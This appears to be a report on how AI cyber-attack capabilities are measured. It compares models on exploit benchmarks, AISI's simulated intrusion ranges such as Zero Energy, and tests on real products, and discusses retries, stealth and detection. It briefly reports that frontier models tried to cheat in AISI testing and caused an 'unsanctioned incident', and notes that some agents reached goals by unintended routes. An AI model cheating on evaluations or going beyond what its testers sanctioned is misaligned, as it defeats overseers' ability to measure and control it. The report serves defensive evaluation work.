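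The cause isn't clear. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received after its first tests, is one possible cause, but that version was stronger. It took over The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network, in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The comparison with GPT-5.5 still lists 3 of 10, the original version's result. AISI may also have changed some tasks or rerun them. The Decoder counts 95 tasks in the suite, one fewer than AISI's later total, so the suite was probably still changing.

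In any case, the differences are small. All of these percentages are consistent with 21 expert tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts. If that is right, Mythos Preview went from 77 successes to 72, and GPT-5.5 from 70 to 75. OpenAI's card gives a margin of error of plus or minus 15.9 points for GPT-5.5. If the 105 attempts were independent, the usual 95% margin would be only about 9 points, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one. The two models were level on this test, and the differences between their scores are too small to rank them.

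### Tasks built on known vulnerabilities

CTF designers invent the flaws in their challenges and usually put them in small programs. For a test closer to real software, evaluators take a documented vulnerability, rebuild the old version of the program that contained it, and give the model a task involving that vulnerability.

How much a test reveals about a model's ability to attack depends on the task. BountyBench uses 40 web application flaws that earned their finders a reward, and has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching them. A model that writes a good patch has understood the flaw, but this mainly shows that it is useful to defenders. To exploit the same flaw, the model must find a sequence of actions that does some damage.

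CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities in 40 web applications. A model succeeds if it achieves any one of eight outcomes, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges. It gets a description of the flaw in the "one-day" version and only a general goal in the "zero-day" version. The name "zero-day" is misleading, because the flaws are public and the software's makers know about them. Here it means only that the evaluator hasn't told the model which flaw to look for.

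The best early agents exploited up to 13% of CVE-Bench's flaws, according to Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*. CAISI later compared several models on both CVE-Bench and Cybench, as part of an evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
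| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Claude Opus 4 scored almost 27 points below GPT-5 on the Cybench puzzles but matched it on the CVE-Bench web applications. Kimi K2 Thinking scored lower than gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on Cybench but higher on CVE-Bench. An evaluator who had run only one of these benchmarks would have misjudged how the models compare on the other.

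Comparing CVE-Bench scores from different testers is also risky. OpenAI, for instance, runs only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble moving the rest onto its own systems. It uses the zero-day version and withholds the applications' source code. With this setup, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than earlier OpenAI models.

Reproducing a flaw is often easier than exploiting it. CyberGym has 1,507 such reproduction tasks from 188 software projects. The model reads a description of an old vulnerability and must write an input that crashes the program. To check that the input triggers the right flaw, the grader also runs it on the patched version, which should not crash. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February 2026, succeeded on 74% of the tasks.

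A crash shows that an attacker can reach the flaw, but it usually does little more than stop the program. To steal something, an attacker has to use the flaw to take control of the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests how often models can do this. It uses 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system) and V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to get its own code running on the target with privileges it shouldn't have. It proves success by retrieving a secret that only such code could reach.

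Opus 4.6 managed this on 12 of the 520 tasks involving ordinary programs, or about 2%. Those tasks came mainly from CyberGym's collection, on which the same model could trigger nearly three-quarters of the flaws. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because some flaws can crash a program but can't give an attacker control. Wang and colleagues estimated for Epoch AI that 60–70% of the full 898 are exploitable in the default setting. But that explains only a small part of the gap, so in early 2026 a very good score for reproducing flaws didn't imply much ability to exploit them.

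The gap then began to close. Mythos Preview exploited 107 of the 520 vulnerabilities and 157 of all 898. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the 898. These tests had standard defences, such as memory randomisation, switched off. Wang and colleagues found that success rates fell substantially with the defences on, though not to zero.

ExploitGym counts a success only if a second AI agent, acting as judge, decides that the exploit used the intended flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks. Only 157 of these counted as successes, so in the other 69 the model apparently got in some other way. The 157 figure is the right one for judging whether the model can exploit a flaw someone gives it, but 226 is better for estimating how many of these targets it could break into.

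### Giving credit for part of an exploit

A pass/fail score can't distinguish a model that almost wrote a working exploit from one that never found the faulty code. ExploitBench deals with this by dividing exploitation into 16 separately graded capabilities. It uses 41 past vulnerabilities in V8, and gives the model the patch for each one, so finding the flaw is not part of the test. The capabilities fall into five groups, each harder than the one before:

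1. Run the faulty lines of code.
2. Trigger the flaw, so that the vulnerable version behaves differently from the patched one.
3. Read and change memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage from such flaws.
4. Read and change memory outside the sandbox.
5. Take control of the program and run code of the attacker's choice.

A program checks each capability, with no human or AI judge. If an agent claims that its code can read memory, for example, the grader writes a random number at some location and checks whether the code returns it. The number and the arrangement of memory change between rounds, so an agent can't pass by memorising an answer.

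In the May 2026 results, the eight publicly available models usually reached the faulty code and often caused a crash. Under the standard set-up, only GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox, and only for one vulnerability. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran code of its choice for 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested its own models, which is a reason for caution, but the benchmark's designers checked the results and transcripts.

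Lee and Brumley also found that the public models' progress depended heavily on the type of flaw. Several gained some control over memory through flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for code in web pages. None did so through flaws in V8's compiler, where the attacker has to reason about how the engine rewrites code while running it. A benchmark with only compiler flaws would have missed the public models' partial success. The type of flaw made little difference to Mythos Preview.

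Partial credit was useful again in July 2026, when CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3. The leading American models, which CAISI ran with safeguards disabled, averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder. TechInformed reports that the most capable of them exploited an average of 20 of the 41 flaws to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. A pass/fail count would have hidden this lead because Kimi K3 would have scored zero.

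Even a system with a perfect score would have left much of a real attack undone. The attacker would still have to find a flaw that victims haven't patched and lure them to a malicious page. If this worked, the attacker would control roughly one browser tab and would need further exploits to take over the whole computer.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Models have saturated one narrow cyber test after another. Irregular says recent models have mostly saturated even the tasks it rated as hard. GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's professional CTF challenges, so the company did not run them on GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more computation.

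Tests often saturate below 100% because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the maximum. It suspects the true maximum is lower, because the instructions don't make it very clear that the model has to use the flaw described, and a model that crashes the program through a different flaw gets no credit. Near the maximum, a difference of two or three points may reflect which model guessed better on the badly written tasks.

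The argument over Mythos Preview in spring 2026 shows how misleading benchmark comparisons can be. Anthropic had kept the model from general release, saying its ability to write exploits was a great leap. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, scored about the same. Epoch AI thinks both sides had a point. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others used the later version, but on benchmarks where both models scored near the top, which left little room for a difference to appear.

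The difference was clear on harder tests. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, the later version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated networks. The first two didn't exist when Anthropic announced the model. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say no public exploit benchmark was then hard enough to measure the model's ability, so the company had relied on asking it to find zero-days and write exploits for them.

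AISI's narrow suite is now near its limit as well. Six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. The newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this low cap when it computes time horizons, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, because without it the models succeed too often for the calculation to work. Scores on the expert level are lower, at around 70%, but that level has so few tasks that the scores can show only large differences between models.

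Saturated tests can still show that a cheap or openly available model has caught up with the best models of a year earlier. AISI found in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 of AISI's narrow tasks. But a developer whose new model gets full marks on a saturated test learns only that it is at least as good as its predecessor.

### Whether puzzles predict attacks

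Critics say narrow tests are poor proxies for real attacks. The designer ensures that each task has a solution and usually tells the model where to look for it. Real operations also require many skills in sequence, which is why Irregular calls tests of isolated tasks useful but insufficient.

There is good evidence for this criticism. GPT-5.5 had exhausted OpenAI's CTF challenges, but when OpenAI had it spend days looking for vulnerabilities in widely used, well-defended software, it found promising flaws and never produced a complete exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something useful. The bakery challenge doesn't test whether a model can judge which leads deserve more work. Irregular saw a similar drop, with GPT-5.5 succeeding on 92% of attempts at its short vulnerability tasks but only 26% of attempts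 at its long attack scenarios.

Narrow tests can also overstate some models' abilities more than others'. On AISI's narrow tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, but on the network test, The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 performed at the level of Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but at the level of Opus 4.5 on the network test.

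However, longer tests have weaknesses that narrow ones don't. AISI considers its network comparison weaker evidence than its narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks and many narrow tasks. Narrow tasks also cost less. On those that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A full run on The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, as much as five or six narrow tasks. The lower cost makes it affordable to repeat tasks, test many models and rerun everything when a new version arrives.

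Testing a skill on its own also makes a failure easier to interpret. When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through The Last Ones, AISI couldn't tell from the record alone whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. A narrow task that requires only that step can help distinguish between these explanations. If the model solves it reliably, the failure on the network is more likely due to weak planning or persistence, which general improvements in AI agents may fix without more security training.

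## Tests of whole attacks on simulated networks and real software

A model can have every skill that an intrusion requires and still fail to carry one out. For example, an agent might break into the instrument maker's file server and, in its first hour, find a password in an old configuration file. The password doesn't work on any machine the agent can reach yet, so the agent moves on. Six hours and several machines later, it reaches a backup server that the password would open. If the agent no longer has the password, or can't find it in thousands of lines of earlier output, the attack ends there. A test of single skills would probably miss this weakness, because the agent can read a configuration file and log in.

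Evaluators call the ability to put many steps together "chaining". To measure it, they give an agent a final goal and let it work out the steps. AISI began building simulated networks because even its expert-level puzzles tested skills in isolation, while real attacks can involve dozens of steps on several machines and take human experts days or weeks.

### The arithmetic of long attacks

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the agent has a 90% chance of completing each one, and any failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing all 32 is 0.9³², or about 3%. On average it would complete fewer than nine steps. It would need a success rate of almost 98% on every step to complete the whole attack in half of its attempts.

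An agent that can recover from failure is much more likely to finish an attack. If it notices that a step has failed and gets one more try, with the same 90% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99% (1 − 0.1²) and its chance of finishing the attack rises to 72%. A third try raises the chance of finishing to 97%.

Retries help only if the failure was a slip, such as a mistyped command. If half of the failures happen because the agent lacks knowledge that it can't work out, even unlimited retries raise the success rate per step only to 95%, and the chance of finishing to 19%. To get past a step it can't do, the agent would have to find a way around it. A real network often has one, but a simulated network built around a single route may not.

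Long chains also make small improvements look large. An agent that finishes a 32-step attack 30% of the time has an average success rate of about 96.3% per step, counting retries. If that rate rose to 98.4%, the agent would finish 60% of the time. So a model whose completion rate doubles may have become only two percentage points more reliable at each step. The doubling still matters to network defenders, but it doesn't mean the model has learned to do something new.

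The steps of a real attack aren't equally hard, and a model that can never do one of them can't finish the attack, however good it is at the rest.

### Planted paths, hardened networks and real products

What a result means depends on how the target came to have a weakness.

In a range with a planted path, the designers add the weakness on purpose. AISI describes its early ranges as networks in which experts arranged machines, services and vulnerabilities into a sequence, starting from the attacker's first point of access. The designers can measure how far each model gets, and because they know the attack is possible, they know that a model that fails has missed something it could have found. A success shows only that the model can break into a deliberately weakened network.

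The designers of a hardened range without a planted path try to make the network secure, so an attacker has to find something they overlooked. Success is much more impressive than on a range with a planted path, but failure is harder to interpret because there may have been no way in. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI could not have told whether the models were weak or the network was secure.

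Evaluators can also test models on real products, whose flaws nobody planted for a test, which removes the worry that the target is unrealistic. However, criminals could also use any new flaw a model finds, so the evaluator has to keep the details secret until the maker has fixed it, and outsiders can't check the result until then. Makers also change their products with each update, which makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's.

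### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's best-known range with a planted path. Its 32 steps run from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI records the average number of steps completed and how many runs reach the end.

AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, but none of the seven models completed a whole attack.

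The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole range. The ten remaining steps would take the expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for each completed step, so counting steps makes a model look closer to finishing than it is.

The hours are rough estimates. When AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave 20 hours for the same 32 steps.

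Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts. Since the three successful attempts completed all 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18, so its failed attempts usually went further than a typical run by Opus 4.6.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish in AISI's tests, also succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10. Ten attempts per model are too few to rank them. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as six to three about 37% of the time. The progress since 2024 is clear, because GPT-4o rarely got past the second step.

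AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. AISI said it did not know whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The Last Ones had no defenders and none of the usual defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has only seven steps. An agent with a 90% success rate per step would finish it 48% of the time without retries, so judging by the number of steps alone, it should be much easier than The Last Ones.

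Cooling Tower was harder. The most recent models in AISI's paper completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty because the designers decide where one step ends and the next begins. They could have split each of Cooling Tower's steps into five without making the attack harder.

The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary office computing. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. When steps must be completed in order, a model that fails at one step is never tested on the later ones. An evaluator who mainly wanted to know about industrial equipment could start some runs after the office network.

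The newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It was the first model to finish both ranges. This is better evidence of progress between the two versions than the increase from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones, because no earlier model had completed Cooling Tower.

### Zero Energy

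By April 2026, AISI could see that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models. The hardest of the ranges that replaced them was Zero Energy, the network described at the start of this report. AISI published the results on 1 December in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The network's defences included single sign-on, which handles staff logins centrally, and a separate workstation for administrators, which helps keep the most valuable passwords off the ordinary machines where intruders tend to look for them. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, relying on another outlet's summary, that the NCSC examined the design and found no complete route to the target. If so, the models found a route that the NCSC's specialists had not. But at least one mistake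 was made while building the network, and a review of the design could not have revealed it.

A run succeeded if the agent recovered the main administrator's scrambled password:

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

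An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Headlines featured this time, but the median across its twelve runs was almost three times as long.

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row rule out mere luck, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so Zero Energy's pass-or-fail score was already saturated for them the first time AISI used it, and only their time and cost distinguish them.

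The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, Engadget reports. Some news coverage contrasted the five months with the five hours it took to solve the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

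#### How the models got in

The agents received only the objective. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different machines. They also built tools or repaired existing ones, according to Help Net Security. This work drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems, and communication protocols. AISI said none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour.

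That is probably partly because the earlier ranges didn't require it. Someone following a planted path mostly needs to recognise known kinds of weakness, and original research would have wasted tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol had the same network and goal as the Astra models and never succeeded, so the change in the test can't be the whole explanation. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The results therefore show a large difference between the models under these conditions, but they don't prove that Sol was incapable of completing Zero Energy.

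It is less clear how the Astra models compare with Mythos Preview. AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, so nobody knows how Mythos Preview would have done. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* nevertheless says the tests show that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much, partly because there is no list of steps to count.

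#### What the result leaves open

The most important caveat is that the router error gave the agents a head start. They could forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach even the domain controllers, the servers that manage logins on a Windows network. Mathur reports that AISI describes this as a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an attacker already had a foothold.

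The range was meant to test whether a model could get through a network whose builders had done most things right, and nobody knows whether the Astra models would have succeeded if the router had worked as planned. The error arguably made the test a more realistic picture of how companies get hacked, since real companies misconfigure routers too, and the reviewers of this network missed the mistake. In the next version, AISI will test the two starting points separately, one outside the network and one inside.

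AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, because they worked poorly on a network of virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. Credential Guard makes it harder for an intruder who controls one computer to steal the login secrets stored on it and use them on another. Intruders often move through Windows networks this way, so switching off Credential Guard may have helped the models considerably.

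The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the network was at least ten weeks out of date. Many real companies are further behind, but one that installed updates within hours, as the NCSC advises, would have been a harder target.

The absence of cloud services and everyday users could have made the attack easier or harder. A small network is easier to navigate, but this one also offered fewer ways in because it had no employees to trick and no forgotten servers that had gone years without updates. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

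The main finding is that two models repeatedly worked out their own route through a network with fairly strong defences, starting without a password. Some of the conditions held the models back, such as the lack of internet access, and AISI says a human steering the agent could have improved the results. It remains unknown how the two would have done if they had started outside the network or faced the defences that AISI switched off.

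### Real software and hardware

FrontierCyber, one of Irregular's test suites, uses current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. The agent receives a security objective that can be checked, such as running its own code on a particular system. Irregular does not plant a flaw or prepare a route to the objective. Depending on the challenge, the agent may have to discover a new vulnerability or may be able to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

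GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges, or 38% of the total, compared with 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular tested both models on the same snapshot of the suite, so the targets did not change between tests. Neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be the hardest.

The 86 successes don't represent 86 new discoveries, because some challenges can be solved with known vulnerabilities. But Astra found several zero-days that Sol had not. Irregular describes three of the discoveries in general terms, and they differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them.

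The most serious flaw was a memory error in a widely used open-source database. Astra turned it into an exploit that ran commands with the database's privileges, and Irregular reproduced the flaw in several versions, including the latest. An attacker who could connect to a vulnerable server could read its data. This comes close to a complete break-in, but a careful company would not allow connections to its database from the internet.

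Astra also found a flaw in the part of a common browser that runs the code in web pages, and got its own code to run there. But Irregular had disabled the browser's content sandbox, so the challenge covered only part of an attack. Under ordinary settings, the attacker would need another exploit to escape the sandbox.

The third flaw, in an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. The attacker would first have to get such an app onto the victim's phone, and the flaw wouldn't give them control of the device. But they could use it to hide a bank's warning message, for example.

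FrontierCyber therefore provides good evidence that a model can defeat the security of real products, but most real intrusions also involve mistakes that a company makes when it connects those products. In 2026, AISI ran a small exercise in which several models looked for such misconfigurations in its own research platform. Using less than £150 worth of tokens, one model found a chain of five steps that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data and running programs without any action by the victims.

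Nobody had planted this route. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The exercise was a single case study meant to make the platform safer. It still provides evidence that Zero Energy did not, because the weakness was in a working system that people used every day.

### Long scenarios

Irregular uses CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, to measure how well an AI agent can chain the steps of an attack. The agent has to plan an operation, adapt to what it finds, and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

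Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. If the scenarios count equally towards the average, its success rate on those nine was about 66%, so most of its failures were on scenarios that it solved on other attempts. An attacker would get more out of such a model than the 59% average suggests only if they could start again after a failure.

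Irregular and AISI each reached a conclusion about Astra that seems to contradict the other's, but both are probably right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular says that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI says that Astra compromised a hardened network in every completed run. That network, Zero Energy, was hardened in the sense that its builders followed many good practices, but it lacked Credential Guard and recent updates. Irregular doesn't define a fully hardened target, though "fully" suggests a stricter standard. OpenAI's highest risk rating for cyber capability also refers to hardened targets, so the rating depends partly on how evaluators define the word.

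### What changes when defenders respond

No person or AI system defended the networks in AISI's ranges. Zero Energy's automated protection didn't stop the Astra models in any completed run, but Haigh said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

A defender can make long attacks less likely to succeed by making retries risky. The agent with a 90% chance of success on each of 32 steps will always finish eventually if its failures are only slips, it can retry without limit, and nobody is watching. If each failed try has a 20% chance of alerting a security team that immediately and permanently removes the agent, its chance of finishing drops to 49%. With a 50% chance of detection per failed try, it drops to 18%. If every failed try is detected, it drops to 3%, the same as if the agent could not retry at all.

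The ability to recover from mistakes therefore helps much less against an alert defender. A clumsy, persistent model and a careful one might get the same score on The Last Ones, but the careful one would be far more dangerous to a company with a good security team.

Existing range results can't show whether a noisy model is able to work quietly. AISI's early ranges didn't penalize noise, so a model that made a lot of it may have had no reason to be quiet. Irregular's short evasion tasks give a better hint. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on them only about half the time, which suggests that staying hidden would be a real obstacle for it, but the tasks are few and involve security software, not people.

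Speed also matters, because detection is useful only if defenders react in time. Diario TI reports that Haigh thinks attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable. If a company received its first warning as soon as the attack began and took 24 hours to shut the intruder out, it would have stopped the median run by GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra would have finished more than eight hours before the company acted. The newer model's advantage on Zero Energy saves time and money, and against a defended network it could also decide whether the attack succeeds.

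Human hackers already hold attack-and-defence competitions, in which each team receives the same programs with the same hidden flaws and has to keep them running. A team earns points by exploiting the flaws in its opponents' copies and loses points when opponents exploit its own, so it must attack and repair at the same time. An exploit can stop working within minutes if the other team fixes the flaw. In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held such a competition between fully automatic systems, years before language models could attempt one.

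This format could show whether a model adapts when its target changes, which an ordinary puzzle can't. It also doesn't saturate easily, because the opponents improve along with the models. But a score depends on the opponents, so a model that beats weak teams in March and loses to strong ones in October may still have improved. The teams also know they are under attack and concentrate on a handful of programs, whereas a company's security team has to notice an intruder among thousands of ordinary events.

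AISI said in April 2026 that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Adding a defender to Zero Energy would not make a fair test, because the network has no everyday users. Almost any unexpected login would have to be the intruder, and even a mediocre defender would catch it. A fair test needs simulated employees who forget their passwords, install odd software and log in at midnight. It also has to penalise the defender for disrupting their work, as the competitions do when a team's programs stop running. Otherwise, the best defence would be to disconnect everything.

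## The security expertise evaluators need

A team of good machine-learning researchers who have never worked in security might want to test whether a model could steal patient records from a hospital. They could make mistakes in designing the test, running it and explaining the result, and they probably wouldn't notice them.

### Where an evaluation needs a specialist

Evaluators need security expertise to choose a realistic threat to test. Researchers who have read about website flaws, for example, might build a hospital website with a flaw in its search box. A specialist who had investigated hospital break-ins might tell them that the thieves in her cases logged in with a stolen password, without using the website. Even if the test worked perfectly, the researchers could learn little from it about the threat to hospitals. To avoid this, Irregular bases its long scenarios on research into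 real attacks, and it says that each of its evaluations draws on expertise in AI, security and the theory of evaluation.

Next, the researchers need a task that is solvable but not trivial. They might leave the default password on the records database, so that even a weak model gets in on its first guess. Or they might block a connection that the attack depends on, so that even an expert would fail. Either way, the score would look normal. A specialist, preferably one who didn't build the task and doesn't know where to look, can catch both mistakes by attempting it.

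Experienced evaluators make these mistakes too. One AISI task was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the tests that led to the incidents of July 2026, other configuration errors led agents to treat the goal as unreachable within the rules when it was reachable, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

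AISI has its own cyber specialists but still brings in outside ones. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page, quotes AISI thanking the firm for helping to design and build the ranges in AISI's paper on multi-step attacks. This suggests that range-building skill is scarce even in a well-staffed government institute, though a supplier's testimonial is poor evidence of the quality of its work.

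After the runs, someone has to read what the model did, check any vulnerability it claims to have found, and interpret the result. If the model copied the patient database in 3 of 10 runs, the danger to real hospitals would depend on how closely the simulated network resembles theirs and how quickly a real security team would notice the theft. A machine-learning researcher could easily overlook an important difference between the simulated network and a real one. According to Help Net Security, for example, AISI cautioned that Zero Energy is unusual in having no cloud services, which most organisations now use to manage logins.

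### How far the specialisms differ

One security specialist wouldn't be enough for the hospital test. Someone can spend a whole career in one of these fields and be a beginner in the others:

| Field | What the specialist understands | What a realistic test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications | How a site decides who may see or change each piece of data | A working site with several kinds of user |
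| Binary exploitation | How compiled programs use memory, and how an attacker can take control of them | The exact vulnerable version, with its usual defences on |
| Cloud services | Which accounts and programs may act on behalf of which others | A set of permissions as tangled as a real company's |
| Mobile devices | What a phone allows each app to do | Real or emulated phones with typical apps and settings |
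| Industrial control | The machinery as well as the computers that run it | Controllers connected to real or simulated machinery |
| Social engineering | What makes people trust a false request | People to deceive, or a convincing substitute for them |

Industrial control is probably the specialty furthest from the others. For Locked Shields, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise, the SANS Institute, a training organisation, prepared a power generation system with nearly 70 physical control devices and 100 virtual machines. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* explains that defenders can see their decisions affect physical equipment, as turbines slow down and circuit breakers open. The exercise was for human teams, but a comparable AI test would require the same knowledge of industrial equipment. A web specialist might be able to confirm that a model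 had reached the controllers, but not predict whether its next command would do nothing, trip a safety system or wreck a turbine.

Social engineering is difficult to evaluate because a fraudster's success depends on how a person reacts. A test therefore needs either human subjects or someone who can judge what would fool people. An expert in memory errors would have no special ability to judge whether an accounts clerk would believe a fake invoice. AISI has developed a way to measure how text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

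Security knowledge can also be specific to a product. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 18 experienced professionals to rate ten vulnerabilities. One was unsure what privileges an attacker would need because the flaw was in an unfamiliar application framework.

### Whether evaluators must understand an attack

The range of specialisms suggests an argument that evaluators can't assess attacks they don't understand:

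1. To assess whether a model can carry out an attack, an evaluator must either build a test that requires that attack or recognise the attack when the model attempts it.
2. Both of these take knowledge of that kind of attack.
3. The knowledge is specialised, and expertise in one field doesn't make someone competent in another.
4. No evaluation team has experts in every field.
5. So every team faces some attacks that it can't assess.

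The third and fourth premises are hard to dispute, but the first doesn't account for tests that score only the outcome. An evaluator can put a secret where only a successful attacker could read it. If the model returns the secret, the evaluator can tell that it got in without knowing how.

AISI scored Zero Energy by checking the password hash, so it could count the Astra models' successes without having planned a route for them. The argument's conclusion is too strong, because evaluators can detect a successful attack they didn't think of.

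However, the hash showed only that the models had reached the goal. The router error had let them skip a stage that the test was supposed to include, and a computer would have given the runs the same score without the error. Recognising the error required knowing which connections the router should have refused, and understanding why it mattered required knowing that breaking into a network and moving around inside it are separate problems. Without that knowledge, AISI might have announced that the models could break into a hardened network from outside, a much more alarming claim that the runs didn't support.

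Outcome scoring also doesn't show why a model failed. GPT-5.6 Sol never recovered the hash, but it could have been one step away, lost or struggling with a broken tool. Some attacks don't end with a secret that can be submitted as proof. If an intruder changes the drug doses in a hospital's records, for example, a specialist would have to decide which changes count as success and how a computer could check them.

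A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. Somebody has to be able to follow an attack afterwards, even if no evaluator thought of it in advance, or the result is easy to misinterpret. This is much less demanding, because understanding an attack is usually easier than discovering it. Meeting this requirement could still become a serious problem if models start using attacks that specialists can't follow even with a full record.

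### Checking claimed vulnerabilities

A model's report of a new vulnerability may sound convincing and still be wrong. A specialist tries to reproduce the flaw on a clean copy of the software's latest version, with ordinary settings. The specialist also checks whether anyone has already reported it, and works out what an attacker would need to use it and what they would gain. The software's maintainers, who know the code best, then get a private report and can confirm or reject it. Sorting through many such reports is called triage.

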